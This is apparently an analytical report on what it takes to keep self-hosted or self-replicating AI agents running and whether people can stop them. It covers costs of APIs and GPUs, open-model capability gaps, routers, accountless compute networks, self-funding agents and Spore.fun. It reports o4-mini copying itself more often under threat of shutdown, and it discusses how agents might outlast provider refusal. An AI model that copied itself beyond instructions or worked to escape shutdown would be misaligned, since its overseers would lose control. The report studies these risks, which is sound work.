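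When the researchers added that a failed agent would be shut down and replaced, o4-mini made copies in three trials instead of two. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that pressure to survive can override a constraint, but one extra trial is weak support for that. The result for the plain instruction is more useful to an owner. An agent that repairs servers needs permission to restart things and perhaps to rent a replacement machine, and limits on its login and the hosting account will restrict it more reliably than a sentence in its prompt.

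### From one deployment to months of upkeep

In all of these experiments, a trial ends soon after the copy works. An owner needs the server to keep working for months, and much of the upkeep in that time has nothing to do with deployment. A short trial is unlikely to include a memory leak or an engine bug that produces wrong answers without crashing. The agent would have to diagnose such a bug while reasoning on the faulty engine. Somebody also has to decide whether a security patch is worth the risk of updating a working server.

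Over months, an agent's ability to maintain its server also depends on its files. If it fixed a driver problem in March and the problem returns in August, it has to find its notes from the first repair. OpenClaw limits how much of the files it puts in the prompt, so the agent may have to think to look for an old repair note. A short trial can't test this because the whole history still fits in one prompt.

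Ten trials are also too few to establish the reliability that repair requires. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten. At the 95% confidence level, ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%. With two servers and no shared fault, an agent that repairs 74% of breakdowns would last about 175 days, and one that repairs all of them would last 7,290 days.

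A researcher would need to see about 300 successful repairs in a row to be confident that an agent's success rate is above 99%. If each server broke down once every 60 days, that would take 100 servers about six months. Breaking the servers on purpose would be faster, but the test would have to include slow and silent faults, since a script can already restart a crashed engine.

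## What each option costs and how capable it is

Closed API providers charge for each token an agent sends or receives, while GPU rental companies charge for every hour a server is on, even when the agent isn't using it. An agent that runs every half hour to check its messages therefore costs little on an API and a lot on a rented server. The server can be cheaper for an agent that works day and night, or for a group of agents that share it.

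### The break-even point

A server and an API cost the same when

tokens per hour = hourly cost of the server / API price per token

A server that costs $2 an hour breaks even with an API that charges $1 per million tokens when the agent uses two million tokens an hour. If the agent uses fewer, the API is cheaper.

The server also has to be able to process that many. If S is its hourly cost, p the API price per token and Q the most tokens it can process in an hour, it breaks even when it is busy for this share of its capacity:

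u = S / (p × Q)

The $2 server can process at most 10 million tokens an hour, and it has to run at 20% of capacity to match the API's cost. If this break-even fraction, u, is above 1, the API is cheaper even when the server runs at full capacity.

Finding p takes some work because providers charge different prices for different types of tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's leading public model. A cache read, which reuses input stored from an earlier call, costs $0.20 per million tokens. This discount matters a great deal to agents because most of each request repeats the one before.

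Suppose an agent makes two calls a minute without a break. Each call sends 50,000 tokens, 48,000 of them from the cache, and gets 500 back. On Fable 5.2, one call costs

(48,000 × $0.20 + 2,000 × $8 + 500 × $40) / 1,000,000 = $0.0456

That comes to $5.47 an hour for 6.06 million tokens, or about $0.90 per million. Without the cache, the same call would cost $0.42, nine times as much. The calculation leaves out Anthropic's separate charge for writing to the cache, which would raise the cost somewhat.

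According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a simulated cyberattack that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, or $0.85 per million tokens. AISI estimated that the same run would cost $46 ($0.46 per million) with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 (about $0.012 per million) with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. AISI based these two estimates on the developers' advertised prices but ran the models elsewhere, so its actual costs may have differed.

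GPU rental rates depend on the company, the length of the contract and demand. The table uses round figures of $2 an hour for one 80-gigabyte GPU and $16 an hour for a server with four NVIDIA B200s. These are illustrative, not quoted prices. The break-even volume is proportional to the rate, so a GPU at $3 an hour must process 50% more tokens to break even than one at $2.

| Server | Assumed cost per hour | Break-even with Fable 5.2 | Break-even with GLM-5.2 over an API | Break-even with DeepSeek V4-Pro over an API |
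|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 80 GB GPU | $2 | 2.2 million tokens an hour | 4.3 million | 170 million |
| Two such servers | $4 | 4.4 million | 8.7 million | 340 million |
| Four B200s | $16 | 18 million | 35 million | 1.3 billion |
| Two such servers | $32 | 36 million | 70 million | 2.7 billion |

An API price cut raises all of these thresholds. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 launched on November 9 at 20% below the price of Fable 5.1, which had cost $10 and $50 per million tokens. A server that matched Fable 5.1 on price would have to process 25% more tokens to match Fable 5.2. A team renting a server on a long contract can't respond to such a cut until the contract ends.

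### An idle agent and a busy one

The busy agent above uses 6.06 million tokens an hour. An idle agent might only answer OpenClaw's half-hourly heartbeat. If each of its 48 daily turns sends 15,000 tokens of files and receives 250 tokens back, it uses 732,000 tokens a day, about as many as the busy agent uses in seven minutes.

On Fable 5.2 the idle agent costs $6.24 a day, almost all of it for input. Anthropic offers a five-minute cache and a one-hour cache. The five-minute cache expires long before the next heartbeat, so each heartbeat costs the full input price. If the harness used the one-hour cache, the files would still be cached at each heartbeat, and the daily cost would fall to about $0.62 plus the cost of writing to the cache.

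| Option | Idle agent, 30 days | Busy agent, 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 without the hour-long cache | $187 | $3,940 |
| GLM-5.2 over an API | At least $10 | $2,010 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro over an API | At least $0.26 | $52 |
| One 80 GB GPU | $1,440 | $1,440 |
| Two such servers | $2,880 | $2,880 |
| Four B200s | $11,520 | $11,520 |
| Two such servers | $23,040 | $23,040 |

The idle figures for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek are minimums because AISI's averages come from long runs, in which most input was probably cached. Even if the true costs were ten times higher, they would still be far below the price of any server.

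Renting a GPU costs about $66 per million tokens for the idle agent and $0.33 for the busy one, because the rent is the same and the busy agent uses 200 times as many tokens. An owner could turn the server off between heartbeats if the rental company bills by the minute. But the engine would then have to reload the weights before every turn, and the company might have rented the GPU to someone else in the meantime.

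A single GPU becomes cheaper than Fable 5.2 when an agent works about nine hours a day. Four B200s never become cheaper for one agent, since it would have to work 70 hours a day. If three busy agents shared the server, it would cost the same as Fable 5.2, and if six shared it, the same as GLM-5.2 over an API. With a second server for repairs, it would take six and twelve agents.

The second server is by far the most expensive safeguard in the table. An agent on a single server could instead call Fable 5.2 only for repairs, which would cost about $33 for six hours of work on a fault. With one such fault every 60 days, that is $16 a month, compared with $11,520 a month for a second set of B200s.

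Buying hardware lowers the hourly cost, but the cost is still fixed. The $30,000 local setup that OpenClaw recommended in May 2026 costs $1.14 an hour over three years of continuous use, before electricity and repairs, and the owner pays the full $30,000 at the start.

At these prices, self-hosting a single agent costs more than using DeepSeek's own API, however busy the agent is, so an owner who does it is paying mainly for control. A $2 GPU would need to serve 28 busy agents to match V4-Pro on cost, and it would be running a much smaller model. Large providers save money by processing many customers' requests together on the same GPUs. DeepSeek may also be selling below cost, in which case the price might not last.

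Price per token can also mislead when one model uses more tokens than another. Willison, citing the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, called GLM-5.2 "quite token-hungry". AISI avoided this problem by comparing the cost of whole tasks. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. The comparison slightly favors the cheaper models because it omits every task they sometimes failed, where the owner would have had to pay for another attempt.

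### How far open weights trail closed models

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines the results of many benchmarks into a score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's estimate in October 2025 was around three months, according to its *Open-weight models*.

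The newest estimate of how far open models trail closed ones is from December 3. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures each major open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4. It was still the best open model on December 3, when its lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Most of the flagship open models listed were two to six months behind at launch.

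A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability if closed models have just improved quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in November and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, an 18-point difference with a lag of three months. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in ways that lowered the Chinese models' scores somewhat, so part of the difference may come from the new tests.

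Government testers have found longer lags than Epoch's average. In an April 2026 evaluation, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It later judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, a lag of only four months.

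AISI tested only cyber skills and put the lag at four to seven months. The lower figure comes from short tasks that each test one skill, and the higher one from long simulated attacks. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025. But AISI warned that open models might not repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. By October, Epoch AI put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on its own cyber index. This gives no sign that the gap kept shrinking, but it doesn't prove that the gap widened again, because the two organizations used different tests.

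The lag may also grow because the US has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and American labs have made it harder to train a model on the output of theirs (distillation). Tom's Hardware reported a forecast that the lag could reach nine months for Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in the same month.

For an unattended agent, the age of its model may matter more than the gap between open and closed models. An agent that stays on a Claude Opus model until Anthropic shuts it down will end up running a 13-month-old model. If an owner replaced a self-hosted model every few months, the agent would usually be closer to the frontier, but the owner would have to rebuild part of the serving stack each time.

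### Open models that fit on one GPU

All the open models in these comparisons need several GPUs. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes, according to Willison. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would still need about 377 gigabytes, so it would fit on the four B200s but not on one. DeepSeek V4 Pro is about twice as large, with 1.6 trillion parameters, according to the AI tools site Kimchi. An owner who can afford only one GPU has to use a weaker model.

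| Index | Closed model | Leading open model | Open model that fits on one 80 GB GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, May 2026 | GPT-5.5: 158.2 | Kimi K2.6: 151.6 | Qwen 3.5 Flash: 144.9 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | Qwen 3.8-27B and Inkling 2 Mini: 20 each |

Qwen 3.5 Flash is Alibaba's hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, so it should be a good guide to what an owner could run on one GPU. Alibaba released it in February 2026, and OpenAI's o3 had scored higher, at 147.3, in April 2025, which puts the small model about 10 months behind the frontier. This fits Epoch's August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer GPUs match the best models of the day within a year. The small model scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's flagship until the autumn of 2025. But Epoch's margin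 of error for it runs from 141 to 151, so it could be anywhere from slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to nearly as good as Kimi K2.6.

The November scores look much worse for small models. Qwen 3.8-27B and Inkling 2 Mini, a new American model from Thinking Machines, scored less than a third as high as Fable 5.2 and less than half as high as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The two indexes use different scales, so the gaps can't be compared directly, but both put single-GPU models well below the leading open ones.

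At the assumed rental rate, a single GPU costs $1,440 a month. The same money would pay for about three weeks of nonstop work over an API by GLM-5.2, which is far more capable than the small models a single GPU can run. A single GPU makes most sense for an agent with plenty of simple work, or for an owner who won't risk another company withdrawing the model. A small model may also be worse at repairing the server it runs on.

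### Long agent tasks

In March 2026, some people debating the risk of self-copying agents thought open models were too weak for long autonomous work. On that view, any agent capable of surviving alone would depend on one of a few companies with closed models, and that company could cut it off.

The claim was reasonable at the time. The best open model on Epoch's index was Kimi K2.5, with 148.2 points, compared with 156.1 for GPT-5.4. But an index of general ability is only indirect evidence about long tasks, in which an agent must keep track of a plan and recover from its own mistakes over hundreds of steps.

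The most direct test since then is AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older. Sonnet 4.5 was not at the frontier when it came out.

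This result supports a weaker version of the March claim. The best open model of June got through about a third of the steps in a long attack, matching the best closed model of the previous November. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has only a few of these simulations. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. Only losing track of the plan would count against open models for ordinary agent work.

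Other tests of GLM-5.2 gave mixed results. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* reports that it was the only open model near the top of Arena's agent leaderboard, where its strongest setting matched Claude Opus 4.8 with reasoning turned off. The Decoder found that, on tests of tool use, it nearly tied with Opus 4.8 on MCP-Atlas but fell well behind on Tool-Decathlon. In June, an owner could reasonably have chosen it for long coding jobs but still preferred a closed model for an agent that must use many unfamiliar tools.

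The open models that followed were stronger. CAISI reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on preliminary cyber tests run with AISI. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were "genuinely capable" of many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. By contrast, they say nobody used DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, for economically valuable work. Their judgment is about commercial use and doesn't look at long tasks separately.

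In Epoch's October report on Firefox, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. At GLM-5.2's average price, $1,000 buys about two billion tokens, 20 times the limit in AISI's simulation. The result shows that an open model can do difficult technical work with a large budget, though the money may have paid for many separate attempts rather than one continuous task of that length.

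Developers now also build open models specifically for long-running agents. According to The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play*, Meta released one, Muse Spark Open, in October, but it scored below Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on coding tasks they carry out by typing commands.

The March claim therefore no longer holds for the leading open models on tasks that take a skilled person several hours. It still looks right for models that fit on one GPU, since none of the strong results above come from models that small. It may also be right for the hardest long tasks, where closed models have moved further ahead since June.

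The usual measure of how well a model handles long tasks is its time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human expert work, that it completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates these horizons, but they give little help for comparing recent open and closed models. As of August 2026, the log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists no open-weight model after Kimi K2 Thinking, which METR added in November 2025. Testing an open model takes METR extra work because it has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and won't keep METR's private test tasks.

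Even a long time horizon wouldn't show that a model can run an agent for months. METR points out that the figure measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model can act alone. An agent that handles email and looks after its own server has to do thousands of short, mostly easy jobs without making a serious mistake. If it makes 50 decisions a day and one in 10,000 does lasting damage, it will probably cause such damage within 200 days, whether its model scores 47 or 65.

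## Arrangements between a closed API and owned hardware

An owner can avoid depending on one company's API without buying a GPU server. The agent can call several closed APIs through a router, which is software or a service that forwards each request to one of them. It can use hosted open weights, an open-weight model that a third party serves over an API. The owner can load open weights onto rented GPUs. Or the agent can run on a computing network, a marketplace where many machine owners sell capacity to anyone who pays, with no customer account required.

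For each arrangement, the table lists the parties that could stop the agent on their own by refusing to deal with it. It leaves out the owner, who can stop the agent in every arrangement, and any company that hosts the harness. "Payment company" means a bank or card company that decides to block the owner. An expired card doesn't count, because that is an upkeep failure.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the agent alone | What the owner can do next |
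|---|---|---|
| One closed API | The provider, a payment company, the provider's government | Switch to another company's model |
| Several closed APIs, with an account at each | A payment company if one card pays for all of them, a government with authority over all the providers | Pay another way, or switch to open weights |
| Several closed APIs through a router company | The router company, a payment company, the router company's government | Open accounts with the providers |
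| Hosted open weights | The host, a payment company, the host's government | Use the same model at another host |
| Open weights on rented GPUs | The rental company, a payment company, the rental company's government | Load the weights onto another company's machines |
| Computing network without accounts | Whoever controls the network's software or marketplace, an issuer that can freeze the currency it uses | Rent GPUs from a company |
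| Owned hardware | The electricity or internet supplier, a court or police force that seizes the machine | Change supplier, or restore a backup on new hardware |

The developer of an open-weight model can't stop an agent that runs the model on a hosting company's machines, so Moonshot AI can't stop one that runs Kimi K2.5 this way. If the agent's owner buys the hardware, no hosting company can stop the agent either, but everything is then in one building. If the internet supplier disconnects the owner, the model still runs, but the agent can't reach email or the web. If the police take the server, the owner can download the weights again but may have lost the only copy of the agent's files.

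Governments appear in most rows because they can give orders to the company that serves the agent. The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline was an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department sends to tell a particular company that it needs a license. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented for export controls to cover AI models and access to them. The letter went to one company, so an agent that used a router could have switched to another company's model. The government could presumably send a similar letter to a company that hosts open weights, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

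### Routers and fallbacks

A router can be a program on the owner's machine that holds a separate key for each provider. If one provider suspends the owner, the owner loses only that provider's models. A router company is more convenient because the owner has one account and one bill, but it can close that account and cut off every model at once. The company can also withdraw a single model, as Vercel did with Fable 5.

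A second provider helps more when its outages don't coincide with the first's. Suppose each is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down together for only 13 minutes a year. On September 3, Claude and Grok had trouble at the same time for at least 93 minutes, which is about seven years of overlap at that rate. A router company adds outages of its own. If it were down 0.1% of the time, the agent would lose nearly nine hours a year.

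Companies that resell models also set their own retirement dates. Databricks, a data platform company, sells access to closed models and hosts open ones. According to its *AI models maintenance policy*, Databricks withdrew GPT-5.2 Codex on July 16, 2026, a week before OpenAI did.

When a developer retires a model with less notice than Databricks promises, Databricks tries to give other customers the remaining time by sending their requests to a similar model at the same price. Since November 19 it has also redirected calls for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An agent that calls the older model keeps running, but its owner may not notice that the model has changed.

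Databricks marks some models as "legacy" before it deprecates them, and from then on only customers who used the model in the previous 30 days keep access. An agent that hadn't used its fallback model for a month could therefore find it unavailable when the main model failed. The weekly test call that suits a repair API would also prevent this.

### What survives a change of model

When a router switches the agent to another company's model, the agent keeps its files, tools and instructions. But the owner probably wrote the instructions by trial and error with one model, and another may respond to them differently.

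DigitalOcean, a cloud company that hosts models and agents, advises customers in its *Model Support Policy* to review their prompts when they switch models, because the newer model follows instructions more precisely. For example, if an owner wrote "check the calendar before every reply" because the old model kept forgetting to look, the new one might check it even before a reply that only says thank you.

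Behavior that comes from training is harder to move than a prompt. In an experiment published in April 2026, researchers tried to move a persona, a consistent character that a model plays, from one set of weights to another. They took the persona from Reddit, and its prompt tells the model that it has awakened and exists to "become" rather than to serve.

The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-4o on 224 conversations until it favored the persona even without the prompt. The persona, running on this model, then discussed its own replication with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which explained fine-tuning and asked what a successor should keep. Claude turned the answers into a specification that listed topics to cover, typical users, vocabulary and things to avoid. It then wrote the user's side of 50 conversations, and the persona wrote the replies. The researchers trained an ordinary GPT-4o on these conversations,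 and then Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

Each model rated seven descriptions of identities it might be switched to, on a scale from −2 to +2. The score is the persona's rating minus the average of the other six. Each condition had four trials, and the scores below come from models without the persona's prompt.

| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | −1.08 |
| GPT-4o | 224 conversations designed by the researchers | +0.88 |
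| GPT-4o | 50 conversations specified by the persona | +1.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | +0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | The same 50 conversations | +0.42 |

The persona clearly transferred to GPT-4o, but Llama's score rose by only 0.17, which could easily be noise with four trials. The researchers had expected a weaker result for Llama because they trained it on replies that GPT-4o had written.

In a second test, the original persona had to pick out its own answer from a pair, for 50 questions. Guessing would score about 50%. With its prompt in place, the persona scored 58% against the retrained GPT-4o and 52% against Llama, so even the Llama copy passed by this measure. But with 50 questions, a score of 58% is consistent with a true rate from 44% to 71%, so the test would miss a moderate difference.

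The judge also mistook the other answer for its own 78% of the time when that answer came from an ordinary GPT-4o that had only been given the prompt. The researchers had already rewritten the judge's instructions once, after an earlier version preferred Llama's answers to its own 74% of the time. They suspected it was rewarding exaggeration.

Without the prompt, the judge spotted the GPT-4o copies at least 96% of the time, so the prompt produced most of the recognizable manner. An owner can copy a prompt quickly. Neither test measured how well the copies did a job, which most owners would care about more than how the agent describes itself.

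The GPT-4o copies will also become unavailable when OpenAI shuts down their base model in January, while anyone who has the fine-tuned Llama weights can keep running them.

### Hosted open weights

Companies that host open weights also retire them. DigitalOcean emails customers 14 days before it withdraws a model, and requests to the model return a 404 error after that. It typically supports the two or three most recent stable versions of a model, so customers using an older version will probably lose access to it. However, the only models on its retirement list in March 2026 were Claude models.

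Databricks gives 30 or 90 days' notice before withdrawing a model, and its 2026 list of withdrawals includes many open models. On October 30 it withdrew Kimi K2.7 and told customers to move to Kimi K3. The same day it withdrew version 0813 of DeepSeek V4 Pro and suggested a model from DeepSeek's smaller Flash line as the replacement. If 0813 is a date, as in other DeepSeek names, Databricks stopped serving that version 78 days after its release, a shorter period than for any model in the earlier table of closed models.

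Customers who followed Databricks' advice often ended up with quite a different model. To replace Llama 3.1 405B, Databricks recommended OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, which comes from another company and is less than a third of the size.

The owner of an agent on Llama 3.1 405B could instead move to another host, because the weights were still available. The agent would need only a new address, key and model name. Customers who lost Claude Opus 4 in June 2026 could not do this, because Anthropic had not released the weights.

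The two hosts may serve the model differently. For example, one might compress the weights to 4 bits per parameter or use a faulty chat template. The owner should run the old and new hosts side by side, as they would when switching models, though there should be less to fix.

Hosts drop models that few customers use, so an owner who waits for years may find that no host still offers the model. The owner would then have to rent GPUs instead of paying per token. For a model the size of Kimi K2.5, renting would cost about $11,520 a month at the rates assumed earlier.

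### Rented GPUs

A rental company can close an account or switch off a machine while the customer is still paying. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper about agents that pay for themselves, identifies this as the weak point of an agent that has money but runs on one host, because shutting down the machine stops the agent "irrespective of its balance".

Some providers rent out hardware on terms that let them take it back. Amazon, for example, sells spare capacity at a discount and can reclaim it with two minutes' warning. That is enough time to save files but not to load a large model elsewhere.

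Losing a rented server does less damage if the owner has prepared for it. At one gigabit per second, copying the 600 gigabytes of Kimi K2.5 to a new machine takes about 80 minutes. Finding four B200s at another company could take longer. The owner also needs an account there, and opening one may require proof of identity.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal carried out an executive order from January 2021 that aimed to keep foreign hackers off American servers. According to *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the companies would also have to make sure that their foreign resellers checked customers, and report certain transactions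 involving large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks.

The proposal had not become a rule by March 2025, the date of the copy used for *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies. If it took effect, an agent could still run on a rented server, but the cloud provider would have to verify the person or business behind a foreign account. American customers might also face some checks, since the provider would have to ask every customer for some information to find out who is foreign.

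Chip location checks would apply to the hardware instead of the customer. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, proposed that exported AI chips have a way to verify their location. Such a check might show that a server had been moved to a prohibited country. It wouldn't show who was renting the server or which model was running on it, so it would affect an ordinary agent only if its rental company had obtained the chips illegally.

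### Computing networks without accounts

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, describe networks that pay people to lease out their spare machines, then sell that computing capacity for cryptocurrency. They argue that this removes single points of failure and makes agents resilient to a central shutdown. If a machine's owner refuses to serve an agent, only the part running on that machine stops.

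One company may still control the software that connects buyers to sellers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), a survey of work that combines AI with cryptocurrency, notes that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". A company that runs the marketplace or can change the software on every machine has much the same power as a rental company.

A model's size also limits the choice of sellers. A model like Kimi K2.5 needs several large GPUs that work together on every token, so an agent can't spread it across hundreds of home computers without it running much more slowly, and few sellers may have a suitable server. Allen and colleagues think small jobs such as inference are likely to be cheaper on these networks than with a cloud company, but they found no systematic benchmarks comparing the two.

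Some networks use trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that keep the machine's owner from reading or altering the program inside. Hu and Rong write that this makes an agent resistant to human interference at the hardware level, but the owner can still switch the machine off. Allen and colleagues describe attacks in which the operator interrupts the program and restores an earlier state, which would erase whatever the agent had learned since then.

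Hu and Fangting (2026) go further in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* and say that nobody can stop an agent on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of computers maintain. Their paper is a work of speculative design about a fictional technical standard from 2035 that requires every such agent to have a human owner and a named heir.

But the paper also lists parties that could refuse the agent. Websites could delist it, issuers of stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money) could freeze its funds, and services that feed outside data to the blockchain could stop answering it. A blockchain's participants can also act together, as they did in 2016 when they halted a rogue program on Ethereum through a disputed change to the whole network's software. An agent that reasons with a language model also depends on whoever runs the model.

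### Agents that pay for themselves

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains the resources it needs to keep running and acts without ongoing human participation. They describe four levels leading to such an agent.

| Level | What the agent can do | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools, with a human sponsor who supplies accounts and money | Ending the process or revoking its credentials |
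| 2 | Earn and spend enough to cover its costs | Shutting down the machine or account it depends on |
| 3 | Start copies of itself on other machines | Removing copies faster than new ones start |
| 4 | Also change its own strategies, tools and code as conditions change | No single administrator, according to the paper |

An agent reaches level 2 when, over a chosen period such as a week,

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

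Level 3 depends on a second inequality:

rate at which new copies start > rate at which others take copies down

The first condition was hard to meet when the paper appeared. Qu and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a leading agent completed 2.5% of freelance projects, though newer models probably do better. They also mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and reportedly earned about $200 in a week.

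At the prices calculated earlier, $200 a week would cover a busy agent on DeepSeek's own API for V4-Pro, which costs about $12 a week, but not a single rented GPU at $336 or Fable 5.2 at about $920. The first inequality therefore pushes an agent with little money toward a cheap hosted API, where one company can refuse to serve it.

An agent whose expected revenue exceeds its costs may still run out of money if it has a bad month or the revenue arrives late, so it also needs savings.

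The second inequality doesn't guarantee survival either. Suppose each copy starts a new one every 20 days on average, and others take each copy down after 30 days on average. The inequality holds, but if the agent begins as a single copy, the line has a two-in-three chance of dying out, because the first copies may be taken down before they replace themselves.

That calculation assumes that takedowns happen independently. If every copy calls the same closed API under one account, the provider can stop them all with one decision. Qu and colleagues point out that a developer who shares a wallet with the copies could also stop them all by withdrawing the money. Their cost formula treats inference as something the agent buys and has no term for the provider refusing to sell it.

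Qu and colleagues respond to the objection that cloud companies, platforms and governments will prevent self-sovereign agents. They argue that central control "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread across providers and countries. This is more convincing for open weights, which several companies can run, than for a closed model, which an agent's copies can reach only through the model's developer or a company the developer supplies. They also admit that economic difficulty explains why no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet.

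### What a wallet changes

Allen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of autonomy. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on one's own perception and learning, and today's agents have a good deal of it. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. Companies that sell "agentic wallets" often claim that a cryptocurrency wallet makes an agent autonomous because it can then earn, spend and survive by itself, which Allen and colleagues call a misconception.

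A wallet lets an agent pay without asking a person to approve each transaction, though Allen and colleagues say ordinary financial systems can offer this too. It does not make the agent smarter, and the people who run its model or its servers can still switch them off.

They do grant that a blockchain payment system can be harder to censor. A wallet might remove the payment company from a row in the table of refusing parties, although a stablecoin issuer could take its place. The host, the rental company and the developer of a closed model could still refuse, so an agent would have lost access to Fable 5 on June 12 however much money its wallet held.

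Qu and colleagues would not dispute this for an agent at level 2. The disagreement is over whether an agent could use its money to keep moving between hosts faster than people can refuse it. The agent would need open weights, reliable deployment and steady revenue at the same time, and there is little evidence for the last two.

### Spore.fun

The best-documented attempt at self-funding agents is Spore.fun, which the team behind the computing network Phala launched in December 2024. Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted it on X, and paid for its computing out of the proceeds. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could produce offspring with slightly altered settings. If the token did not reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent had to delete itself.

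Hu and Rong followed the experiment from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 of the original agent's posts, traced blockchain transactions and interviewed the developers twice. The rules for reproduction worked as designed. The second generation had two agents, the third had six, the fourth had four and the fifth had one.

By May 18, 2025, all 13 of these offspring were gone. Only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

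Traders known as snipers harmed the agents by watching the parent agents' wallets, which are public on a blockchain, and buying up each new token the moment it appeared. This left little for ordinary buyers and drained the money the new agent needed for computing. Hu and Rong report no case of a company or government refusing to serve the agents.

The developers, not the agents, dealt with this problem. They first wrote a hasty patch that spread the money across seven possible launches. Ordinary buyers complained about the patch, and the developers later replaced it with a multi-stage launch that abandoned any token with suspicious early buying. The project's rules allowed humans only to watch, so these repairs are evidence that the agents still needed human maintenance.

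The agents were also less independent than the project's slogans suggested. Their models ran on the Phala network, their tokens launched through one trading platform, and their audience was on X. Any of the three could have stopped new agents from starting or earning. The people who designed the experiment also ran Phala and had no reason to refuse the agents, so Spore.fun did not test whether agents can survive being refused service.

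## Whether API dependence lets people stop an agent

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic cut off every agent that ran on Claude Fable 5, because it could not separate the users the US government had barred from everyone else. The episode suggests that a closed API comes with an off switch and that the provider holds it. But stopping one particular agent this way depends on four premises:

1. The provider can recognize the agent's calls.
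2. The provider acts before the agent has done its damage.
3. No other model will do for the agent.
4. The provider accepts the cost to its other customers.

It is just as easy to assume that nobody can stop an agent on self-hosted weights. That depends on three premises:

1. No third party can refuse to serve the agent.
2. The server stays up.
3. Someone pays the bills.

Neither argument holds for every agent. A provider can easily stop an agent that someone has traced to a single account, but finding one that nobody has reported is much harder.

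### Four paths to shutdown

*Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 post on agents that copy themselves, treats refusal by the model provider as one of four ways to stop an agent. In its example, an owner, Alice, tells her OpenClaw agent to copy itself to a rented server. While she sleeps, the agent uses her login to set up the server, installs OpenClaw and copies its identity files across. Alice is still in control, but she might forget about the copy, or it might make more copies that she didn't ask for.

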